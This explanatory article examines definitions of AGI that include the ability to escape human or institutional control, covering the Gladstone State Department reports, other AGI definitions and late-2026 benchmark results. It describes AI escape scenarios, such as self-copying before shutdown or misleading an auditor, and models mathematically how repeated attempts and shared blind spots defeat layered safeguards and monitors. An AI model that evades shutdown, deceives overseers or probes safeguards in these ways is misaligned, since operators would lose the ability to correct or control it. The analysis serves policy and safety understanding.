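# Defining artificial general intelligence by its ability to escape human control

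## The definition and its parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though the exact threshold varies from writer to writer. Experts still disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here, according to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online policy paper. The earliest definition in *AGI*, a primer from the AI evaluation organisation METR, comes from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

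Some policy writers have since added the ability to escape human control to the definition of AGI. They define AGI as an AI system that outperforms humans across economic and strategic domains and can, acting on its own, get around the human and institutional controls on it, whether or not it is conscious.

### Four parts

The definition first requires that the system match or outperform humans across stated domains. Economic domains are roughly the kinds of work people pay for. Strategic domains are the activities that decide contests for power, such as long-term planning, persuasion, cyber operations, intelligence and military command.

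The next part of the definition is autonomy, which means acting without a person directing each step. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), puts autonomy on a separate scale from performance. At the lowest level, the human does everything; at the next, AI is a tool under full human control; at the highest, AI operates fully autonomously. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible but does not determine which level people choose, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in its summary of the paper. For example, a bank could use the same very capable model as a drafting aid or as an agent with a budget.

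In the definition, autonomy applies only to the escape. The system must find and use a way around its controls without human help. If a thief copies a model and strips out its safeguards, the model has not escaped in this sense, because the thief defeated the controls.

The circumvention condition requires that a system be able to get around its controls in this way. Human controls steer a system directly, through instructions, supervision, correction, restricted access and shutdown. Institutional controls work indirectly, through laws, regulators, courts, company governance, audits and markets. For example, a system gets around a human control if it copies itself to an outside server before its operator can switch it off, and around an institutional control if it misleads an auditor.

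This condition concerns capability, or what a system is able to do, rather than propensity, or what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, is able to open the neighbours' front door but usually doesn't. The distinction is easy to lose because much of the worry about AGI is about propensity. People fear both that a very capable system could resist shutdown and that it would choose to.

Finally, a system meets the definition by what it can do, whether or not it is conscious or sentient.

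Two related terms also need defining. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It is broader than circumvention, because METR includes both cases where people passively give up oversight and cases where a system actively undermines it. Usage is still unsettled, and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, complained in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that policymakers must act without a shared, workable understanding of the term. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The boundary between AGI and ASI depends on which humans a definition uses for comparison. The top performance level on the DeepMind scale, "Superhuman", means outperforming all skilled humans, and a strict reading of "outperforms humans across all domains" sets about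 the same standard.

### The Gladstone report

The model case for this definition is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report written for the US State Department in February 2024. It sets out an action plan against the use of advanced AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it. Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who had run an AI start-up, and Mark Beall is a former Defense Department official. They wrote the plan at Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. The contract was worth $250,000, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, commissioned the report to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

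The plan is not US government policy. Its cover carries a disclaimer saying so, and a State Department official stressed the same point to CNN, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris described Gladstone as a neutral source of technical analysis. Beall had left the company by the time the plan came out, and on the day it was published he launched a political action committee to campaign for AI safety legislation.

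In footnote 3 to the executive summary, Harris and colleagues define AGI as a system that can outperform humans "across all economic and strategically relevant domains". They give the example of making practical long-term plans that are likely to work under real conditions. This footnote doesn't mention control. Footnote 4 covers loss of control through alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the system the goals its makers intended. They call this a potential failure mode, under which a future system "could become so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". On this wording, a system counts as AGI if it can outperform humans across these domains, whether or not it escapes their control.

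The State Department also funded a companion study by the same authors, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), which the action plan cites as its "Deliverable 2". The survey had set a different threshold for AGI less than four months earlier. Its glossary entry on AGI combines all four parts.

| Part | Harris and colleagues, survey glossary, November 2023 | Harris and colleagues, action plan footnotes, February 2024 |
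|---|---|---|
| Performance | Outperforms humans across "a broad range" of economic and strategic domains | Outperforms humans across "all" economic and strategically relevant domains |
| Autonomy | Attached to circumvention | Not mentioned |
| Circumvention | AGI "may have the capability" | Absent from the definition; escape appears separately, as a possible failure |
| Consciousness | Expressly set aside | Not mentioned |

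According to the glossary, such a system "may have the capability to autonomously circumvent human or institutional controls", including any its developers impose. The glossary does not define "human control" or "institutional control", so readers have to supply both meanings. Because of the word "may", the clause excludes nothing when read as part of a definition, and a system that cannot get around its controls could still qualify. The clause is most naturally read as an expectation that the ability would appear in AGI, included because it was thought important. The glossary therefore connects AGI with the ability to escape control, but only loosely.

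Another entry in the same glossary suggests why Harris and colleagues expected this. They call a system controllable if its developers can still correct its goals or behaviour after failing to get them right at the start, and they add that the systems of the day were controllable "by virtue of their limited capabilities". If so, more capable systems should be harder to control. But this is an empirical prediction that could turn out false for some very capable system, and a definition that assumes it would hide the question of whether such a system can be controlled.

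The performance condition also varies within the survey. In the executive summary, AGI matches or exceeds human performance across all economically useful tasks. In the opening chapter, AGI exceeds human capabilities across all, or nearly all, economic and strategic domains, which the survey presents as the industry's use of the term. In the glossary, the range is only broad. Only the glossary entry mentions circumvention, so the survey does not use the fuller wording as a fixed formula.

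The full action plan runs to 247 pages, and Gladstone supplied it on request. Published extracts describe the danger in stronger terms than the executive summary does. According to one passage, quoted in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, AI nearing AGI-like levels of capability "may become effectively uncontrollable". According to another, which Time printed, systems built with current techniques "could behave adversarially to human beings by default". Egan found AGI described as the primary driver of catastrophic risk from loss of control. These are all claims about what AGI might do or cause, and none of them makes escape part of the definition of AGI. The plan's layout fits that reading. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, went through it section by section and found loss of control listed as a category of risk alongside weaponization.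 He agreed that the risk was real but thought the plan defined it too narrowly, because people under competitive pressure might hand power to AI systems without any alignment failure, in which case no controls would have been circumvented.

Harris and colleagues could word the definition loosely because they used it for the modest purpose of showing officials which companies and research to watch. Their footnote 2 defines "frontier AI labs" as organisations that build cutting-edge general-purpose systems and whose research aims at AGI or could plausibly lead to it, and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also use the term to specify which incidents they want an early-warning framework to cover and which alignment research they want the government to fund.

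For legal triggers, they instead suggested licensing tiers based on the amount of computation used to train a model. In the version Mowshowitz describes, the tiers begin at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and they considered models in the top tier too dangerous to develop for now because of the risk of losing control. A score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could also move a model up into the middle tier. One of the report's authors replied under his post that all the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations. Whatever the thresholds, a regulator following the plan would measure computation and test scores, and would not have to decide whether a model was AGI or could escape human control.

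### Joining the conditions is a choice

Most texts define AGI by performance, without requiring an ability to escape human control. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says AGI is "usually defined" as a system that can match or exceed humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes autonomy and economic performance in its definition, but not escape. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the policy research institute RAND, uses a working definition limited to most economically useful cognitive work. According to the report, AGI in that sense could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. That forecast does not apply to a definition that also requires the ability to escape human control, because systems would have to develop that ability too.

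Writers who worry most about control also mostly keep it out of the definition. METR defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. It then lists loss of control among the risks, after biological weapons, cyber offence and manipulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 that discussed potential loss of control alongside misuse and proliferation. Both treat loss of control as something to prepare for in a world with AGI. US Senate bill S. 2938, the clearest text to combine high capability with the ability to escape control, calls the result "artificial superintelligence".

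Labels are a poor guide to these concepts in any case. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that terms for advanced AI often lack clear distinctions and that people use them interchangeably. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech at an AI safety conference, Beall (2025), for example, spoke of a race towards "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself" and warned that no army could defeat a superintelligence once it had escaped human control. A listener would have taken the two terms to mean the same thing, although the footnotes of his own report distinguish them.

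The two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms every human planner, negotiator, hacker and general. It runs on sealed hardware and stops when its operators tell it to. Skilled testers spend months trying to make it break out, and it cannot. This system would be momentous, since whoever owns it has an advantage over everybody else. It is AGI under footnote 3, but not under the joined definition if circumvention is a real requirement.

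Suppose instead that the testers discover the machine could break out if it tried, but it never tries. It is exactly as obedient as before, yet it now meets the joined definition, because that definition depends on what a system is able to do. The first machine fell outside the category only because it was unable to break out. Anyone who wants obedience itself to count would have to add propensity to the definition, which neither Gladstone document does.

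## Outperforming humans across economic and strategic domains

The sealed machine in the last example was an easy case because it beat every human planner, negotiator, hacker and general. Real systems do some things very well and others badly. Whether such a system outperforms humans depends on which tasks count, which humans it has to beat, and whether it has to beat them on every task or only on most. Definitions of AGI differ widely on these points.

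### The main wordings

The oldest wording comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 nanotechnology conference. He was mainly worried about molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom and copy themselves. He argued that a country with such machines could multiply its arsenal within days or even hours, and that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first. He saw advanced AI as a second route to the same instability. People had always limited the pace of arms production, he argued, because they tire, make mistakes, go home at night and resist being herded into senseless wars. With computers in place of human brains, he wrote, a war machine "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance".

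Gubrud's definition follows from that worry. His AGI must rival the brain, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. His examples in *Nanotechnology and International Security* include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. He had therefore paired economic with strategic work in 1997, before Harris and colleagues did so in their State Department reports. Gubrud mentioned the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he left escape out of his definition. He was more afraid of superhuman technology built for war and divided between rival states.

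OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, without a military criterion, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" allows for failure at some kinds of work, while "highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to guide each step, however good its output. The charter does not list the work, explain how to value it or provide a test. On a page headed *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI describes AGI more loosely as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), AGI had become less prominent in how the company described itself by April 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles.

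The vagueness of the term AGI mattered more in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft than in its mission statement. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause through nearly seven years of announcements. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract also required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

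Profit is an odd measure of capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a modest system if it had a huge market and weak competitors, but earn less from a much more capable one that was too expensive to run or that rivals matched within months. Still, accountants can measure profit, whereas measuring "most economically valuable work" first requires agreement on what that work includes.

The clause did not last. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they announced that the definition and the process were unchanged. But under new terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Neither date depends on anyone deciding whether a system is AGI.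 Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a far higher bar. Its 2024 annual report urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which it described as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equals a competent lawyer, chemist and translator could meet the first standard but not the second, and the second is close to what most writers call superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text from Marine Corps University, also merges the two concepts, treating "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as names for an intellect that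 greatly exceeds humans in all relevant or useful domains.

Alongside their autonomy scale, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a performance scale with five levels above "No AI", rather than a single threshold. An Emerging system equals or slightly betters an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, just below the Superhuman level. Skilled adults are people who have the skill being tested, so a tester would compare a translation system with people who can translate. To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI. They left developing the set of tests for later work.

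*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The paper's version has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

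Each domain is worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. The points in a domain are divided among narrower abilities, so mathematics gives 2% each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Many of the items would be easy for a person, such as naming somebody they met the day before or repeating a sentence in a deeper voice. Hendrycks and colleagues did not specify a fixed dataset, so anyone can run the assessment by hand with the best items available at the time. That makes the score harder to train for, though two testers could reasonably reach different scores.

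GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, with zero in reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Out of ten points in each area, it got ten for mathematics, ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It got four each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, three for speed, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged".

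They acknowledge that their score measures human-level AI and does not directly predict automation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten domains also leave out six sensory, motor or domain-specific abilities that the underlying theory covers. Omitting smell and touch matters little in a test of software, but omitting domain-specific knowledge matters more, because it is what tax lawyers and logistics officers are paid for.

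| Wording | Breadth | Humans to beat | What the system must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Whoever the work would otherwise need | Usefulness in that person's place |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Highly autonomous work |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, as The Decoder described the contract | Most commercially valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Better work, plus returns of about $100 billion |
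| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults, by percentile | Performance on cognitive tasks |
| US-China commission, 2024 | All cognitive domains, every task | The sharpest minds | Performance on cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | All ten domains | A well-educated adult | Answers to adapted human tests |

### Breadth, comparator and evidence

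Requiring a system to outperform humans in "all" domains is stricter than requiring "most", but under either rule the verdict also depends on how the domains are listed. Under an "all" rule one failure disqualifies the system, so each added domain is another chance to fail. A system without hands would fail at "medicine" if that covered both diagnosis and surgery, but would pass diagnosis and fail surgery if they were listed separately. A "most" rule allows failure in any one domain, even if that failure would make the system useless for the purpose at hand. The Gladstone footnote's "all economic and strategically relevant domains" is strictly worded, but "relevant" lets readers exclude domains they think unimportant.

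The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters even more. The median person cannot translate Finnish, read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement, so a system could beat the median person in nearly every profession without being good enough to work in any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult and explicitly excluded the combined knowledge of all such adults. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick sets a higher standard, requiring AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes much human work, including most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

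A third possible comparator is the best organisation. None of the wordings in the table uses it, which is awkward for any definition that mentions strategy, because a country at war faces a whole defence ministry, with thousands of staff, satellites, files and decades of habit. A system might outperform every individual analyst in an intelligence agency and still lose to the agency. "Outperforms humans" could mean beating the analysts individually or beating the agency, which is far harder.

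Cognitive tests are cheap, repeatable and comparable between systems, but high scores may not carry over to real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons for this. Benchmark makers often calibrate against earlier AI systems instead of people, they tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test. Real-world results avoid these problems, but they also depend on things other than the system's ability. Whether an AI doctor cures patients depends partly on licensing law, and whether an AI trader makes money depends on who else is trading.

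A system might also perform well only when somebody asks it the right question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues leaves it unclear whether prompted performance is enough. OpenAI's charter settles the matter with the word "autonomous". The definition that joins performance to escape does not, because it requires autonomy only in getting around controls. A system that gave expert answers on request but never started anything itself could meet that definition's performance condition.

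### Nine domains out of ten

Suppose testers divide all work into ten domains and score a system in each as a percentage of the expert standard. They cap each score at 100 so that exceeding the standard in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. The system scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, which is running a project for months among people who disagree.

| Rule | Result | Is it AGI? |
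|---|---|---|
| Expert standard in all domains | 9 of 10 | No |
| Expert standard in most domains | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Average score | 91 | Yes if the pass mark is 90, no if it is 100 |
| Weighted by economic value, tenth domain worth 2% | 98.2 | Yes if the pass mark is 90 |
| Weighted by economic value, tenth domain worth 40% | 64 | No if the pass mark is 90 |

The system is the same in every row. When scores are averaged, the result depends mostly on the pass mark, which is easy to overlook in the method of Hendrycks and colleagues. They report an average, which suits a measure of progress. But they count only 100% as AGI, and a system can reach 100% only by passing everything, so their definition is an "all" rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition the same way and concludes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail, because a pass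 requires parity across the full profile.

Averages have a deeper problem when the domains depend on one another. A person with a severe deficit in one faculty usually has trouble with many ordinary activities, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out. A lawyer who cannot form new memories is not nine-tenths of a lawyer. The paper's remedy is to vary the averaging rule. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, a generalised mean with exponent p is

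((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and the example system scores 91. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and the score falls to 79. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and the score is 53. Lowering the exponent gives the weakest domain more weight, until in the limit the score equals that of the worst domain, which here is 10. The paper plots a model's score over a range of exponents and uses the area under the curve, so a system gets a high mark only if it does well at both high and low exponents. GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowers its ordinary average by at most 10 points but makes its geometric mean zero, as any single zero would.

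If a definition of AGI weights economic domains by their value, as seems natural, someone has to decide what counts as value. Some benchmark makers choose domains by share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because many tasks don't justify the price of a top model, and that anyone who wants to track the best systems should test them where they will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and biology, and deliberately excludes real estate and government. A system that is excellent at designing chips but very poor at selling houses would score very well under their weights and less well under weights based on GDP, though both scores would be economic measures.

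### What "strategic" adds

Weighting tasks by economic value works particularly badly for war and diplomacy. Generals and ambassadors make up a tiny share of any country's payroll, so a system could be useless at their work and lose almost nothing on a value-weighted score. Yet one decision in a crisis may matter more than an entire industry's annual output. A definition that adds "strategic" also requires skills whose importance has little to do with what the market pays for them.

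Economic and strategic domains overlap. Advertisers persuade for a living, security firms break into networks under contract, and companies plan against competitors. A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work would therefore probably have a good deal of strategic skill too, although "most" leaves room for it to lack that skill. A defence ministry would be more troubled by the reverse case, a system that excels at intrusion and persuasion but cannot run a warehouse or keep accounts. A rival state could do a great deal with it, but the system would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter or under the Gladstone wording, which requires both kinds of skill.

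The performance condition comes closest to the circumvention condition in strategic domains, because an escape from control would draw on planning, persuasion and cyber skills. Measuring these skills well would therefore be useful, but for the most part nobody can yet do so.

One difficulty in measuring strategic ability is that a good move in a negotiation, unlike the right answer to an equation, depends on what the other side does, and the other side adapts. Chess players solved this long ago by playing thousands of games under fixed rules and rating one another on the results. The same approach works for AI systems in games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Wars and trade disputes can't be repeated under standard conditions,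 and luck plays a large part in their outcomes, which may take years to become clear.

In tests of Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, Mollick told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the work went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. A reader can judge the quality of the issues at once, but even for a business this small, only months of trading would show whether the strategy was good.

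Human baselines are also lacking. Psychologists have population norms for vocabulary and reaction time that show how a well-educated adult scores, but no such norms exist for commanders or spymasters, much of whose record is secret. Testing persuasion at full strength would mean manipulating real people about things that matter to them. Cyber operations are the main exception, because an attack on a test network either works or doesn't, so the published evidence on strategic ability leans heavily towards hacking.

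General measures do not fill the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme assigns 1% of the total score to planning and 2% to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. The sample planning task is to schedule a 14-day trip through three European cities with a limited set of direct flights. GPT-5 earned all three percentage points, but we can infer little, if anything, from them about how it would plan a blockade.

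### Where systems stood in late 2026

The best systems had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on tests with clear answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and learns unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and called this effectively human parity on the test.

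Even so, the same model did not lead in every domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Astra led overall, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to what an economic definition measures. In an early attempt, the AI failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho gave it from his own job, although he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Hong and colleagues reported that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6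 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. Newer models followed within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models in the November results met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

Those results also show that whether a model outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. On a data-centre analysis task, two Claude models reached the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not the standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a system that has to check its own work.

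OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, uses the company's internal data to estimate how often its agents finished research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The longer tasks are clearly harder, but none of the definitions above specifies how long a task should be. This matters because the agents finish about half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, while the figures provide little evidence about projects that take several months.

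The kind of work affects success rates at least as much. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

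These numbers measure success on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which are hardly a random sample. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in what people delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The numbers also lack a human success rate for comparison, and human researchers fail at things too. The closest thing to a comparison is a small internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll is strong evidence that the agents are valuable, but it does not show that they can substitute for the researchers who answered. Researchers working on pretraining credited people with every core idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of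 them described ideas that grew out of conversations with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

Because the evidence is mixed, whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on how the definition is worded. No published result puts a system above the sharpest human minds at every task, so nothing yet meets the US-China commission's standard. OpenAI's charter is harder to apply, but agents that fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks their own makers give them are not obviously "highly autonomous" across most valuable work. The scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues stop at GPT-5, several model generations ago. Mollick, using his expert standard for computer work, judged Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" AGI because, in many tasks, it still fell well behind people in important areas.

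When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought AGI had arrived. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have put Microsoft's rights in question under a clause in its contract with OpenAI. That clause had been removed five months before Brockman's remark, so no one had a contractual reason to check whether AGI had arrived.

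## What it means to circumvent human or institutional controls

Whether an AI system can circumvent controls depends on both the system and the controls. A fence that holds sheep, for example, may not hold goats. Because controls differ as much as people do, the circumvention condition is incomplete until it specifies which controls the system must be able to circumvent, just as a claim that a system outperforms humans is incomplete until it specifies which humans.

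The full condition is that a particular system, given certain resources and a certain number of attempts, gets past particular controls with at least a certain probability. Resources include computing power, time, money, internet access and any permissions the operators have granted. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. A system that slips out of view for four minutes before an engineer stops it has evaded a monitor, but few people would say it had escaped.

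The glossary in the State Department survey leaves all of this open, including whether a system must be able to circumvent all controls or only some. Almost any program can get past a sufficiently bad control, so requiring only some would make the condition trivial. No system would qualify if it had to circumvent every possible control, because one such control is never switching it on. A usable definition has to specify a set of controls in between, such as those that competent developers now use or the best that anybody knows how to build.

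In Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide its causes into intrinsic and extrinsic factors. The intrinsic factors are the system's capability and propensity. The extrinsic factors are its deployment context (the use and the setting), its affordances (the resources and openings for action that the setting provides) and its permissions (what people authorise it to do with them). They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because operators can change these immediately, while researchers still understand the intrinsic ones poorly. If operators withdraw a permission that the task doesn't need, the system may become less able to get around its controls, even though the model hasn't changed.

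### Three safeguards and a thousand attempts

Suppose three safeguards stand between a system and the outside world, and each stops 90% of attempts to get past it. If they fail independently, an attempt defeats all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If a system has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard on each independent attempt, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The chance passes 50% at 693 attempts, which might take a human burglar a lifetime but could take software an afternoon. A safeguard's success rate per attempt is therefore of little use unless we know how many attempts the system will get.

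The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and real ones often don't. Two monitors built from similar models may well miss the same things. Suppose each safeguard still stops 90% of attempts overall, but on 1% of attempts all three fail together because of a shared blind spot. An attempt is then about ten times more likely to succeed. If all three always fail together, the second and third add no protection.

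| Attempts | Safeguards fail independently | Shared blind spot on 1% of attempts | Safeguards always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to defence in depth, the practice of combining several imperfect protections so that one may hold when another fails. The paper compares seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail to see how much the failures overlap. This overlap may be growing in practice. Leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. People may then struggle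 to verify the oversight itself, and an overseeing model trained on much the same data as the model it monitors could share its blind spots.

Attempts can also depend on one another. If 0.1% is the chance that the safeguards contain a fixed flaw the system could exploit, a thousand identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But a system that learns from its failures improves its chances as it keeps trying.

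What people do after a failed attempt can matter more than any of this. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the operators notice a failed attempt and withdraw the system. Even with no limit on attempts, the chance that it ever succeeds is

p / (p + d − pd).

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.1%) and operators catch half of the failed attempts, the total risk of escape is about 0.2%. The risk rises to 9% if they catch one failed attempt in a hundred, and if they catch none, the system eventually escapes.

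### The same system in two institutions

Whether a model meets the circumvention condition can depend on how its operator responds to alarms. For example, two companies might license the same model and install the same three independent safeguards, which each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past. At the first company, nobody reads the alarms, so the model could make 1,000 attempts in a year, which gives it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The second company reads them and withdraws the model after one failed attempt, so the chance there is only 0.1%. If a definition requires a 50% chance of success within a year, the model meets the condition only at the first company.

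*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) states that meaningful human control is not binary and can vary between operations, depending on the context and the competence of the people and machines available.

The setting also determines the opportunities a system has to circumvent controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, singles out how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

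A legal definition of AGI based on circumventing controls would be awkward to apply, because a regulator could not permanently certify that a model is or isn't AGI. The answer could change when a customer connected the model to a payment system, or when a security team lost half its staff. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring every model to be tested against the same set of controls, much as crash tests use a standard barrier and speed. It could instead apply the definition to each deployment, which would be more accurate but would require many more decisions.

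### Controls on machines and controls on people

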